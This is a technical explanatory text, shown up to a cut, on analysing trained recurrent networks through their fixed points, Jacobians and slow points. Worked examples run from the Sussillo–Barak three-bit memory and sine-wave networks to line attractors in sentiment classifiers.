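# Reading fixed points and local Jacobians from learned dynamical models

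## What fixed points and Jacobians say about a learned dynamical model

A dynamical system is a rule that determines the next state, or the rate of change, from the current state. Physicists and biologists usually derive such rules from theory. In a learned dynamical model, an optimiser fits the rule to data by adjusting the weights of a neural network, or the parameters of another flexible function, until the outputs match a set of examples. The resulting model can work well even when its builders have little idea how it works.

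One way to understand a learned dynamical model comes from the theory of differential equations. The method is to find the model's fixed points, which are the states where the motion stops, approximate the motion around each one by a linear system, and use these approximations to piece together the overall behaviour. In *Opening the Black Box*, Sussillo and Barak applied this method to trained recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which update their state by applying the same function at every time step. The mathematics is old and mostly simple. It is harder to tell what the results apply to besides the model itself, if anything, because that depends on why someone built the model.

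### State, update rule and flow field

The latent state x is a list of numbers, not directly observed, that the model updates over time and from which it produces its outputs. Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, a survey of neural computation, give the property that makes such a list a state: together with the present input it determines what happens next, so the earlier history adds nothing. A discrete-time model, in the general form that González Laiz, Schmidt and Schneider (2024), in *Self-supervised contrastive learning performs non-linear system identification*, start from, is

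x(t+1) = F(x(t)) + B u(t) + ε(t),  y(t) = g(x(t)) + ν(t).

F is the update rule and g is the readout, which turns the state into outputs y. The inputs u and the noise terms ε and ν are optional. In continuous time, the update rule is instead x' = f(x), where x' is the derivative of the state with respect to time. The function f assigns each state an arrow with a direction and a speed, and together these arrows make up the flow field.

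A fixed point is a state that the dynamics leave unchanged, so f(x) = 0 in continuous time and F(x) = x in discrete time. Researchers look for fixed points by turning off the noise and holding the input constant, often at zero. Changing that constant changes the flow field and, in general, the fixed points.

### The Jacobian and its eigenvalues

In one dimension, the slope of f at a fixed point of x' = f(x) determines whether small displacements from that point grow or shrink. The tutorial *Linear Analysis of RNN Dynamics* (Pollock, 2020) uses the example x' = sin x, which has fixed points at every multiple of π. Let η be a small displacement from a fixed point x*. Since f(x*) = 0 and terms in η² are negligible, η' is approximately f'(x*)η, so the displacement grows or shrinks exponentially at the rate f'(x*). Small displacements grow near x = 0, where the slope is 1, and shrink near x =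 π, where it is −1.

With more dimensions, the Jacobian J takes the place of the slope. It is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the partial derivative of fᵢ with respect to xⱼ. A small displacement δ follows δ' = Jδ. An eigenvector of J is a direction v that the matrix only scales, so Jv = λv, where λ is the eigenvalue. A displacement along v stays along v and changes as e^(λt). Most displacements are a mixture of several eigenvectors, and each component grows or shrinks at its own rate.

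Complex eigenvalues come in pairs, λ = a ± ib, and make the displacement rotate in a plane as it grows or shrinks. The real part a sets the rate of growth or decay, and the imaginary part b sets the rate of rotation. In discrete time, the Jacobian of F multiplies the displacement once per step, so the absolute value of an eigenvalue μ, rather than its real part, sets the growth or decay.

| | Continuous time | Discrete time |
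|---|---|---|
| Stable fixed point | every eigenvalue has a negative real part | every eigenvalue has absolute value below 1 |
| Time to shrink by a factor of e (about 2.7) | 1/\|a\| | −1/ln\|μ\| steps |
| Rotation | b radians per unit of time | the angle of μ, in radians per step |

The spectral radius is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues, so a discrete-time fixed point is stable when its spectral radius is below 1. A negative real eigenvalue μ makes the displacement jump to the other side of the fixed point at each step.

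An attractor is a state or set of states to which nearby trajectories converge, and a stable fixed point is the simplest kind. A saddle is a fixed point that attracts trajectories along some directions and repels them along others. Saddles are often very important. Sussillo and Barak point out that a saddle with a single unstable direction can draw in trajectories from a large volume of state space and then send them to two different attractors. Running the model forward will find attractors but almost never a saddle, so finding saddles requires a numerical search for states where the speed is zero.

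If some eigenvalue has a real part of exactly zero (or, in discrete time, an absolute value of exactly 1), the linear approximation does not settle stability. Rauch's *Conjugacy* gives a two-dimensional example in which the linear part is pure rotation and a cubic term, ε|x|²x, pushes the state outwards or inwards. The fixed point attracts when ε is negative and repels when ε is positive, but the Jacobian is the same in both cases. University of British Columbia's *MATH 552 (2023W1) Lecture 8* (2023) states the Hartman–Grobman theorem, by which the motion near a fixed point with no eigenvalues on this boundary is qualitatively the same as that of its linearisation. Models that hold a continuous quantity in memory tend to have eigenvalues near the boundary, because an eigenvalue close to zero keeps a value from decaying.

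### An example by hand

Sussillo and Barak illustrate their method on a system small enough to solve on paper:

x₁' = (1 − x₁²)x₂  
x₂' = x₁/2 − x₂

The second rate is zero when x₂ = x₁/2. Substituting this into the first rate and setting it to zero gives (1 − x₁²)x₁/2 = 0, so x₁ is 0, 1 or −1. The fixed points are therefore (0, 0), (1, 1/2) and (−1, −1/2). The Jacobian has top row (−2x₁x₂, 1 − x₁²) and bottom row (1/2, −1).

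At the origin, the rows of the Jacobian J are (0, 1) and (1/2, −1). The eigenvalues solve λ² + λ − 1/2 = 0, which gives (−1 ± √3)/2, or about 0.37 and −1.37. They are real and have opposite signs, so the origin is a saddle and nearby trajectories don't spiral around it. The top row of Jv = λv requires v₂ = λv₁, so displacements along (1, 0.37) grow by a factor of e in about 2.7 time units, and displacements along (1, −1.37) shrink by the same factor in about 0.73.

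At each of the other two points, the Jacobian has rows (−1, 0) and (1/2, −1). Both eigenvalues are −1, so both points are attractors. The repeated eigenvalue has only one eigenvector direction, (0, 1). A displacement d in x₁ decays as d·e^(−t), but it also adds to x₂ a term (t/2)·d·e^(−t) that grows until t = 1 and then decays. A classification table from the University of Maryland lists this case as a "twist sink".

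These local facts nearly determine how the system behaves everywhere. If the state starts at (0.01, 0), just beside the saddle, the part of its displacement along the contracting direction vanishes quickly. The rest grows, taking x₁ to about 0.1 after 7 time units, and the state ends up at (1, 1/2). If it starts at (−0.01, 0), it ends up at (−1, −1/2). The border between the two outcomes is a curve that passes through the saddle along its contracting direction, so the system in effect stores one bit, which records the side of the curve where the state started.

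Many learned models run in discrete time, so it helps to write the same system as a map. Euler's method with a time step of 0.1 gives F(x) = x + 0.1f(x). The fixed points stay the same, since F(x) = x exactly when f(x) = 0. The Jacobian becomes I + 0.1J, where I is the identity matrix, and each eigenvalue λ of J becomes 1 + 0.1λ. Linearising and discretising give the same result in either order, which *Analysing Rescaling, Discretisation, and Linearisation in RNNs for Neural System Modelling* (2023) proves for a standard form of RNN. For comparison, the last column of the table gives e^(0.1λ), the exact factor over 0.1 time units.

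| Fixed point | Type | λ | Euler map, 1 + 0.1λ | Exact map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | saddle | 0.37, −1.37 | 1.037, 0.863 | 1.037, 0.872 |
| (1, 1/2) | attractor | −1, −1 | 0.900, 0.900 | 0.905, 0.905 |
| (−1, −1/2) | attractor | −1, −1 | 0.900, 0.900 | 0.905, 0.905 |

An eigenvalue of 0.9 means little without its time step. Converting from continuous to discrete time can also change a fixed point's stability if the step is too large. With a step of 2.5, the Euler eigenvalue at the two attractors would be 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, so the map would move nearby states away from points that attract them in continuous time.

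### Why coordinates matter

The training data don't determine which list of numbers the model uses as its state. If we relabel every state x as y = h(x), where h is any invertible function, and adjust the update rule and readout to match, the outputs stay exactly the same. Output data therefore can't distinguish the two versions.

Extra assumptions narrow the choice. González Laiz and colleagues study contrastive learning, which trains a model to pick out the true next observation from among unrelated ones. They prove that it recovers the true state up to an affine change, y = Lx + b, provided the update rule is invertible, distinct states give distinct observations, and the noise in the dynamics is Gaussian and the same everywhere. The proof also assumes unlimited data and a perfect optimum. The Gaussian condition helps, roughly, because a curved relabelling would make the noise look different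 in different places. Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models*, reach the same affine result for a broad class of models. They also show that if an experimenter can intervene on suitable combinations of latent variables, only the order, scale and origin of the coordinates remain undetermined.

Fixed points survive relabelling. By the chain rule the new flow field is y' = H f(x), where H is the Jacobian of h, and since H is invertible, the new field is zero exactly where the old one was. Differentiating once more gives the new Jacobian, J̃:

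J̃H = HJ + (a term containing the second derivatives of h, multiplied by f).

At a fixed point, f = 0, so the last term disappears and J̃ = HJH⁻¹. If Jv = λv, then J̃(Hv) = λ(Hv), so the eigenvalues stay the same and each eigenvector v becomes Hv. Rauch proves this for continuous time, and *Differentiable conjugacies for one-dimensional maps* (2023) gives the counterpart for one-dimensional maps. *Neural Vector Field Transformations* (He, 2026) adds that the periods of repeating orbits are also preserved.

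He also notes that a relabelling that is continuous but not smooth preserves whether a fixed point is stable, but may change its eigenvalues. For example, on the positive numbers, y = √x turns x' = 2x into y' = y, which changes the eigenvalue from 2 to 1. This relabelling is not smooth at the fixed point, zero, because the square root has no finite slope there.

An RNN can be described equally well by each unit's net input or by its output after the nonlinearity. Pagan, Valente and colleagues (2023) show in *Brief technical note on linearizing recurrent neural networks (RNNs)* that these two descriptions have different Jacobians, WD and DW, where W holds the connection weights and D is a diagonal matrix of each unit's gain at the fixed point. The Jacobians have the same eigenvalues, but the linearised input is u in the first description and Du in the second. A change of context that alters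 the gains therefore changes the linearised input only in the second description, so the claim that "context changes how the network weighs its inputs" can be true in one description and false in the other.

Whether a perturbation is amplified before it decays depends on the units used to measure distance. Suppose we measure x₂ at the attractor (1, 1/2) in units ten times smaller, so that its numerical value is ten times larger. The Jacobian's rows become (−1, 0) and (5, −1), and both eigenvalues are still −1. But a displacement of length 1 in the first coordinate now has length 1.9 after one time unit, whereas in the original units it had shrunk to 0.4.

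Speed also depends on the coordinates. By the flow box theorem, which Rauch also proves, a smooth change of coordinates can turn the flow near any state that is not a fixed point into uniform motion at speed 1. This is a problem for slow points, states where the motion is small but not zero, so that they look fixed on the timescale of the task. A threshold on speed picks out different slow points in different coordinates. Their eigenvalues can change too, because f is not zero there and the extra term in the equation above remains. An affine change has no second derivatives, so it changes only the speeds and not the eigenvalues. Statements about time are safer, because the time a trajectory takes to get from one region to another is the same in any coordinates, as long as the regions are transformed along with them.

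### The model as object and the model as stand-in

Researchers examine learned dynamics for two quite different reasons. Sometimes they want to understand how the network itself performs a task. Its fixed points are then properties of the system they are studying. A search may miss some of them, and the role of a given one may be unclear, but anyone can verify a fixed point by applying F to the state and checking that it doesn't change.

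In other work, the model stands in for a system that nobody can inspect in the same way, such as a brain area where researchers have recorded a few hundred neurons. The model's fixed points are still facts about the model, but whether the brain area has similar ones is a hypothesis, which a good fit to the recordings supports less than one might expect.

Tolle and colleagues separate two sources of error. The data may fit several mechanisms, or the model class may not contain the right one. They simulate three accounts of how a brain reaches a decision: decay towards a single attractor while the input drives the state, accumulation along a line attractor (a line of fixed or slow points that attracts from the sides), and a choice between two wells, each with its own attractor. All three can produce indistinguishable trajectories. A nonlinear model trained on data with interventions recovered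 all three flow fields. A linear model trained on the same data merged the two wells into a single fixed point, because a linear system cannot have two isolated fixed points.

In *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues describe a case that is more worrying because the fit was excellent. They built two networks that add up an input over time: a line attractor, and a feedforward chain, which sustains a signal by passing it from one stage to the next. They then fitted a linear model with five latent dimensions to 5% of the neurons in each. Both fitted models matched the recorded activity well, but both looked like line attractors, which was wrong for the chain. They scored above 6 on a measure that compares the slowest time constant with the next slowest, where earlier work had taken values above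 1 as a sign of a line attractor. Five dimensions are too few to represent a long chain, so the model could reproduce a long memory only with a large eigenvalue.

Accurate hidden states do not guarantee accurate fixed points or Jacobians either. In *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, Zang, Hao and Cai (2026) trained models on simulated voltage and current from the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, the classic description of how a nerve cell fires. The equations contain three hidden "gates", which the models never saw. When the experimenter controlled the voltage, the learned state and the voltage together predicted the fast gate, m, with an R² above 0.99 (voltage alone gave 0.976). Yet the rates of change implied by the model agreed poorly with the true equations on the same samples. This is partly because an error e in a gate with time constant τ contributes −e/τ to the error in its rate of change.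 If τ is 0.1 milliseconds, a state error of 0.01 becomes a rate error of 0.1 per millisecond. Such errors matter for fixed points and Jacobians because these depend on the rates and their derivatives.

Stand-ins are still useful. A fitted fixed point is a specific prediction about what the real system would do after a push, and Qian and colleagues regard direct perturbation of neural activity as the primary way to test such a prediction. A modeller can also replace the single fitted flow field with a probability distribution over flow fields, such as a Gaussian process, and check how many of the plausible flow fields contain the fixed point.

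### What a list of fixed points leaves out

Some systems never settle to a fixed point and instead follow a limit cycle, which is a closed orbit with no other closed orbits nearby. The cycle's stability depends on its Floquet multipliers, the factors by which small displacements grow or shrink over one trip round. A fixed point inside the cycle does not determine these multipliers. For example, at one setting of the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard model of self-sustained oscillation, displacements near the central fixed point grow at a rate of 0.75 and trajectories approach the cycle at a rate of 1.684. In the simplest textbook oscillator with the same growth rate at its centre, trajectories would approach the cycle at a rate of 1.5.

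Fixed points can still be informative about oscillations. Sussillo and Barak trained a network to produce sine waves at 51 frequencies, with a constant input selecting the frequency. In the middle of each oscillation they found a fixed point that existed only under that oscillation's input. The imaginary part of its unstable eigenvalues closely matched the target frequency. This match was not guaranteed, since the trajectories run far from the fixed points.

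Chaos is even harder to infer from fixed points. The Lorenz system, which González Laiz and colleagues use as a test case, has three fixed points at its usual settings, all unstable. Typical trajectories wander around two of them forever without repeating, which the eigenvalues alone would not reveal.

The computation can also happen in transients. In the simplest feedforward chain, every eigenvalue of the connection matrix is zero, so every eigenvalue of the full dynamics corresponds to decay at a single unit's time constant. Yet a chain of D units can hold a signal for up to roughly D times that long, because the signal has to pass through every stage before it disappears. The eigenvectors don't show this because they all collapse onto one direction. Local approximations also become less accurate as the state moves. For a network that classifies the sentiment of text, *Reverse engineering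 recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) reports that linearising at the nearest fixed point predicts the next state to within about 10%, but that errors build up over many steps and the trajectories diverge.

Finally, each new input gives a new flow field, so the state may never reach the fixed point it is heading for. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) documents this in the Continuous Thought Machine, an image classifier that revises an internal state over a series of ticks. The fixed points the paper examines attract strongly, with a median spectral radius of 0.15. But the model's memory changes at every tick and moves the fixed point, so the state follows the fixed point's path one tick behind.

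## A memory network that stores three bits

Training specifies what a recurrent network should output, but not how it should compute it. In 2013, soon after new algorithms made it possible to train RNNs on fairly complicated tasks, Sussillo and Barak tried their method on three trained networks. One stores three bits, one produces sine waves, and one averages the last two numbers it received.

In all three cases the network itself is the object of study, so its fixed points are facts about that network. It is less clear whether another network that performs the same task would have the same fixed points.

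### How the search finds saddles

Running a network forwards almost never finds saddles, and running it backwards in time finds only fixed points that repel in every direction. Suppose a 1,000-unit network has a saddle with one unstable direction. When the network runs forwards, its state drifts away along that direction unless it starts exactly on the border between the two sides, and a rounding error is enough to push it off that border. If the network runs backwards instead, the other 999 directions repel the state.

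Sussillo and Barak therefore replaced simulation with the minimisation of

q(x) = ½|f(x)|²,

which is half the squared speed, or the kinetic energy of an object with unit mass. It is zero at fixed points and positive everywhere else. In discrete time, F(x) − x takes the place of f(x).

This works for saddles because q depends only on the speed of the motion, not its direction. Close to a fixed point, f is approximately Jδ, where δ is the displacement from it, so q is approximately ½|Jδ|². This increases in every direction unless J has a zero eigenvalue. At the saddle in the earlier two-dimensional example, the matrix of second derivatives of q is JᵀJ, whose eigenvalues are 0.12 and 2.13. Both are positive, so the saddle is a minimum of q and a standard optimiser can find it.

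The full procedure is:

1. Run the trained network on its task and pick states at random from the trajectories. The function q can have many minima, so the search needs many starting states, and these ones concentrate it on regions that the network actually visits.
2. Hold the input constant. For tasks with brief pulses this means setting it to zero.
3. Minimise q from each starting state. The gradient is Jᵀf(x). Sussillo and Barak approximated the second derivatives by JᵀJ, which is cheap to compute and becomes exact at a fixed point.
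4. Accept the result as a fixed point if q is about as small as the optimiser's tolerance, which they set to 10⁻³⁰ for the three-bit and sine-wave networks. To collect slow points, stop as soon as q falls below a larger cut-off.
5. Merge results that differ only by numerical error.
6. Compute the Jacobian at each remaining point, with its eigenvalues and eigenvectors.

For an RNN of the form x' = −x + W tanh(x) + Bu, the Jacobian is −I + WD, where D is a diagonal matrix with entries 1 − tanh²(xⱼ). We can therefore compute it from the weights and the state alone. *FixedPointFinder* (Golub and Sussillo, 2018) is an open-source toolbox that implements the procedure and now works with both TensorFlow and PyTorch.

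### Eight memories and the saddles between them

The three-bit network has three inputs and three outputs. Each input is zero most of the time but occasionally carries a brief pulse of +1 or −1. The matching output should take the sign of the latest pulse and hold it until the next one, unaffected by pulses on the other two inputs. Engineers call a device that stores one bit this way a flip-flop. Three flip-flops have 2³ = 8 possible memory states.

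Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 randomly connected units with FORCE, an algorithm that changed only the output weights. The outputs fed back into the network, so changing these weights also changed its dynamics. They then drove the network through all 24 transitions that flip a single bit, searched for fixed points from 600 states on these trajectories, and found 26 distinct ones.

| Unstable directions | Fixed points | Role |
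|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | attractors, one for each memory state |
| 1 | 16 | saddles between memory states |
| 4 | 2 | no obvious use |

To see which memory states a saddle connects, they started the network slightly to either side of it along the unstable direction and let it run until it settled into a memory state. Only 12 pairs of memory states differ by one bit, and some pairs had more than one saddle between them. Hand-designed networks that store eight patterns have no such redundant saddles.

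Sussillo and Barak tested whether a saddle that lies between two memories plays a part in switching from one to the other. For the switch from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1), they increased the strength of the input pulse in small steps from 0 to 1. As the pulse grew stronger, the trajectory came closer to the saddle, until the state crossed over to the new memory. One would expect this if the saddle sits on the border between the two memories and so sets the threshold for switching. They report the test for only one of the 24 transitions, but I see no reason to expect the others to work differently.

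### Oscillations around an unstable point

The sine-wave network mentioned earlier had 200 units and target frequencies between 0.1 and 0.6 radians per second. For this network, the search for fixed points had to include the constant input that selects the frequency. Each of the 51 central fixed points had two unstable directions and 198 stable ones, so a state near one of these points collapses onto a plane and spirals outwards within it.

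To find out why the eigenvalues at these points predicted the target frequencies so well, Sussillo and Barak compared terms in the Taylor expansion of f. On all 51 trajectories, the linear term was at least twice as large as the quadratic one. Corrections to the linear approximation could still be substantial at that ratio, so the frequency match is better evidence for the approximation than the size of the terms. The four slowest oscillations also had a second fixed point outside the trajectory, which Sussillo and Barak set aside because the central one behaved like those of the other 47.

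### Ghosts of fixed points

Sometimes the optimiser settles at a minimum where q is not zero. The gradient Jᵀf can vanish even though f does not, if Jᵀ maps the velocity to zero. Sussillo and Barak call such a minimum a ghost, and illustrate it with this system:

x₁' = x₂ − (x₁² + 1/4 + a)  
x₂' = x₁ − x₂

At a fixed point, x₂ = x₁ and (x₁ − 1/2)² = −a. When a is negative there are two solutions, an attractor and a saddle, which merge when a reaches zero. When a is positive there is no fixed point, but q still has a minimum at (1/2, 1/2 + a/2), where both rates equal −a/2.

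The Jacobian at the ghost has rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1), so its eigenvalues are 0 and −2. (The preprint by Sussillo and Barak prints the second as −√2, but the eigenvalues must add up to the sum of the diagonal entries, −2.) Displacements along (1, −1) shrink by a factor of e in half a time unit. The linear term is zero along (1, 1), so only the small leftover velocity moves the state in that direction. Trajectories therefore converge on a narrow channel and move slowly along it.

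For small a, passing through the channel takes about 2π/√a time units, or 63 when a is 0.01. The ghost would be hard to distinguish from a fixed point in a task that lasts 5 time units, but it could not hold a memory in one that lasts 500.

Linearising around a slow point makes sense only at intermediate distances. The displacement must be large enough for the linear term to exceed the leftover velocity, but small enough for it to exceed the quadratic term. With a = 0.3, a displacement d·(1, −1) from the ghost meets both conditions when d is between about 0.075 and 2.8.

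### Two numbers stored on a sheet of slow points

The third network shows why slow points matter in practice. It had 100 units and received one-second pulses with random values between −1 and 1, at intervals of 5 to 30 seconds. After each pulse it had to output the average of the last two values, so it needed to store two continuous numbers. Someone designing such a network by hand might build a plane of attracting fixed points, with one dimension for each number.

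The trained network approximated this with a two-dimensional sheet of slow points. At every slow point, the Jacobian had two eigenvalues close to zero and 98 corresponding to fast decay. The state therefore returns quickly to the sheet when something pushes it off, but hardly moves along it.

Sussillo and Barak also found two points on the sheet where q was only about 10⁻²¹. They treat these as fixed points but acknowledge that both might be ghosts. One attracts along both directions of the sheet, and the other attracts along one and repels along the other. In simulations of 1,000 seconds, these two points shaped a slow drift across the sheet. An ordinary trial took around 30 seconds, too short for the drift to matter much.

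*Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) describes a similar arrangement in a network that must remember an angle. A loop of trajectories connects a stable fixed point to an unstable one, and it looks like a continuous ring of slow states. The paper argues that such loops are common in memory networks because the loops persist when the weights change slightly.

To test whether the slow points explained the computation, Sussillo and Barak replaced the network with linear systems built around 2,000 slow points with q just below 10⁻¹⁰. A stricter cut-off would have improved each linear approximation but left parts of the sheet uncovered. In each test, they ran the full network during the one-second pulse, because the pulse was too strong for the linear approximation. They then ran the linear systems for 20 seconds, using the Jacobian of the nearest slow point at each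 step.

When a pulse arrives, the network has to store its value as the "latest" number and move the old latest number to "previous". The patchwork's mean squared error relative to the full network was 0.0067 for the first operation and 0.074 for the second, or typical errors of about 0.08 and 0.27 on values that ranged from −1 to 1 in training. The linear approximation therefore describes well how the network stores a new number, but only roughly how it shifts the old one. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021) note in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* that, in general, it is hard to choose which fixed point to expand around in this kind of approximation, and that errors accumulate.

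The sheet did not depend on finely tuned weights. After Sussillo and Barak added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.006 to the recurrent weights, the outputs drifted, but the sheet stayed in roughly the same place. The values of q on the sheet rose, and a new fixed point appeared away from it. The output's mean squared error stayed below 0.01 on average.

### Missing points and arbitrary thresholds

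A search from a finite number of starting states cannot prove that it has found every fixed point. In the three-bit network, the search found 26 and missed at least one. The published equations have no constant terms, and tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), so with the input off, the origin is a fixed point, and if x is a fixed point, −x is one too. All the fixed points except the origin therefore come in pairs, so the total must be odd if it is finite.

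A standard result from topology gives a stronger bound. Call a fixed point even or odd according to its number of unstable directions. In a network like this, where the state always falls back from very large values, even points must outnumber odd points by exactly one, as long as no Jacobian has a zero eigenvalue. A one-bit memory with two attractors and one saddle fits this rule. The published list for the three-bit network has 10 even points and 16 odd ones, so the network must have at least seven more even points. Points with two unstable directions are natural candidates, because three separate one-bit memories would together have six of them and the published list has none.

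The missing points may be far from any trajectory and irrelevant to the task, and they do not undermine the account of how the network switches between memories. But a published list of fixed points includes only those the search found, so a claim that a network has no fixed point of some kind needs more evidence than a claim that it has one.

Katz and Reggia knew of no efficient method for finding all the fixed points of an arbitrary network when they wrote *Identifying Fixed Points in Recurrent Neural Networks using Directional Fibers* (2016). They choose a vector c and follow a curve of states where the velocity f(x) is parallel to c. Every fixed point satisfies this condition, since a zero velocity counts as parallel to any vector, but the curve may have separate pieces, and a traversal can miss fixed points because it follows only one. On one 64-unit network, their method found 694 fixed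 points that an existing solver missed, and missed 476 that the solver found. Even with a very generous allowance for rounding errors, only 86 points were in doubt.

The tolerance also matters, because a state with a given q moves at speed √(2q). A cut-off of 10⁻⁴, the loosest that Sussillo and Barak used for the moving-average network, allows a speed of 0.014 per second, which would move the state about 0.4 units during a 30-second trial. Whether that is slow enough to treat the state as fixed depends on how far apart the network's memory states are.

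Later studies have used very different starting points and acceptance criteria. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) starts from six states for each rhythm, the average state and five slightly perturbed copies, and accepts a point when the squared speed is below 10⁻¹⁰. *Trainability, Expressivity and Interpretability in Gated Neural ODEs* (2023) describes 10,000 runs with 10,000 starting points each, on a version of the three-bit task with pulses of varying size. In one analysis, it keeps only fixed points within a distance of 1 from a state the network visited. Comparing the number of fixed points across such studies would therefore mean little.

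In *From Redundancy to Minimality*, Tamura and Tanaka (2026) avoid the search by using piecewise-linear networks, whose fixed points they calculate exactly by solving linear equations. They train these networks on two- and three-bit flip-flop tasks.

### Storing three bits without eight attractors

Even if the search found every fixed point that matters, results from one network would not show that storing three bits requires eight attractors with saddles between them. For a while, the evidence suggested that it does. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, compared many trained RNNs and found that the geometry of their activity varied greatly with the architecture, while the arrangement of fixed points and the transitions between them often stayed the same.

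Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, suspected that this agreement was partly due to the way people train RNNs, and set out to find other solutions. They first trained a 128-unit network on the three-bit task in the usual way. It had the familiar arrangement, with eight attractors at the corners of a cube and saddles along the edges. They then trained a second network on the same task with a penalty for resembling the first, and a third with a penalty for resembling either of the other two.

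The penalty measures how well a linear map can reconstruct the old network's activity from the new network's activity. Any two networks that solve the task must share the activity that produces the outputs, so Qian and Pehlevan removed that part before comparing them. The direction of the comparison also matters, because if the penalty had measured how well the old activity predicts the new, a network could have kept a copy of the standard solution and lowered the penalty by adding large amounts of irrelevant activity.

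The second network had two groups of unstable fixed points with oscillating directions, and saddles that seemed to lead from one group to the other. None of its fixed points stabilised any of the eight output states. The third network had a fixed point at each corner of the cube, but none was stable. In both networks the activity kept oscillating while the outputs stayed roughly constant.

These results call for some caution because the outputs of the two unusual networks had small but visible imperfections, and ordinary networks typically did better under the conditions used in training. The task also required the networks to hold bits only briefly. Each input had a 10% chance of a pulse at every time step, so a bit had to last ten steps on average, and only about one gap in 200 was longer than 50 steps. However, the third network did moderately better than the ordinary ones when the noise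 was high, so it was not just a poor copy of the standard solution.

Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) largely resolve the worry about performance in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*. They started from five ordinary 64-unit networks, each with eight stable fixed points at the corners of a cube. They found small changes to the weights that would leave the outputs almost unchanged, made one of them, corrected any change in the outputs with a little more training, and repeated. During this process the eight fixed points disappeared, and each memory became a region of state space in which the state kept drifting when the input was off. Most of the drift was in directions that do not affect the three outputs. All the networks they compared, including the intermediate ones, solved the task with an accuracy above 0.999.

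So a network can store three bits without the eight attractors, at least over the delays in these tests. Gradual changes to an ordinary network's weights can even remove the attractors without noticeably hurting its performance along the way. The attractors are better understood as a product of both the task and the training method, which tends to favour simple solutions.

Ordinary training does not always produce a single solution either. Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, trained networks to respond after a delay and found that some used slow points while others used limit cycles, even though nothing in the task was periodic. Which mechanism a network used depended on the details of the task and the learning rate. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent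 Neural Networks*, also report very different internal solutions among networks that perform equally well, although the solutions vary less on harder tasks.

This matters little to someone who wants to understand a particular network, because they can search that network directly, but it matters much more when a trained network is used as a model of a brain. Even if an animal and an RNN can both remember three bits, and the RNN has eight attractors, the animal's brain may not have them. Qian and Pehlevan note that brain recordings often show activity that keeps changing while a memory persists, which fits their unusual networks at least as well as the standard one.

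Networks with the same outputs in training can still behave differently elsewhere, which experimenters can test. When Huang, Ostrow and colleagues adjusted the weights to make networks as different as possible from the original, one network recovered less well after a push to its hidden state, and another gradually lost its memory when the delay was longer than usual. Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, also found differences between solutions when they tested networks outside their training conditions, and they traced these differences to specific dynamical structures.

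## A text classifier that adds up sentiment along a line

Researchers designed the three-bit and sine-wave tasks, so they knew roughly what a solution should look like. It is less obvious what a network needs to remember while it reads a restaurant review. In 2019, Maheswaranathan, Williams and three colleagues searched for fixed points in networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* concludes that these networks mostly count good and bad words and store the count as a position along a line.

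### Reviews, architectures and accuracies

The team used 500,000 Yelp reviews, 50,000 film reviews from IMDB, and the 11,855 film-review sentences of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. A network reads one token (roughly a word) at a time and updates its latent state h. After the last token, a linear readout turns h into a score, and the sign of the score is the prediction.

They trained a standard, or vanilla, RNN on each dataset, along with three gated architectures, the LSTM, the GRU and the update gate RNN (UGRNN). Gates are learned controls on how much of the old state is kept at each step. For comparison, they also trained a bag-of-words classifier, which adds up a weight for each word and ignores word order.

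| Test accuracy | Yelp | IMDB | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.37% | 88.53% | 79.74% |
| Vanilla | 92.96% | 87.08% | 78.09% |
| LSTM | 95.05% | 86.93% | 80.09% |
| GRU | 95.84% | 86.86% | 80.25% |
| UGRNN | 95.67% | 87.96% | 77.74% |

The bag-of-words classifier beat all four RNNs on IMDB and came within 2.5 percentage points of the best one on Yelp. An RNN could therefore do well on this task with a mechanism only slightly more complex than addition.

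### A line of slow points

The main example is the LSTM trained on Yelp. Two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variance in its states over 1,000 test reviews, whereas an untrained LSTM's states spread over many more directions. The team then ran the previous section's search with the input held at zero, starting from states like those the network visits. They accepted a point when |h − F(h, 0)|²/N was below 10⁻⁸, where N is the number of units.

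This gave about 500 points for each architecture. They lie along a single curve that runs in nearly the same direction as the readout weights, so moving along the curve changes the score. Many may be slow points rather than true fixed points. In a network with 100 units, for example, the cut-off allows a speed of 0.001 per token, or a drift of up to 0.175 over 175 tokens, the average length of a Yelp review.

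The eigenvalues show how long the network can hold a position on the curve. Nearly all correspond to fast decay, but the slowest mode (the component along one eigenvector) has a time constant of roughly 1,000 tokens, and the next two roughly 100. At the end of an average review, the slowest mode therefore retains e^(−0.175), or 84%, of the first word's contribution to it, and the next two retain about 17%.

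The team also tested the idea without linearising the network. They started it from random states and ran it with no input, and its speed fell close to zero within a few steps, as one would expect near a line attractor.

### What the network keeps from each word

A network that reads text needs two Jacobians. The recurrent Jacobian, J_rec, contains the derivatives of the update rule with respect to the state, and is the Jacobian used so far. The input Jacobian, J_inp, contains the derivatives with respect to the input. Near a fixed point, a displacement δ changes as

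δ(t) ≈ J_rec δ(t−1) + J_inp x(t),

where x(t) is the vector that represents the current word. The word gives the state a push p = J_inp x, and after k more tokens the remaining effect is J_recᵏ p. In terms of eigenvectors, this is

J_recᵏ p = Σ λₐᵏ (ℓₐ·p) rₐ,

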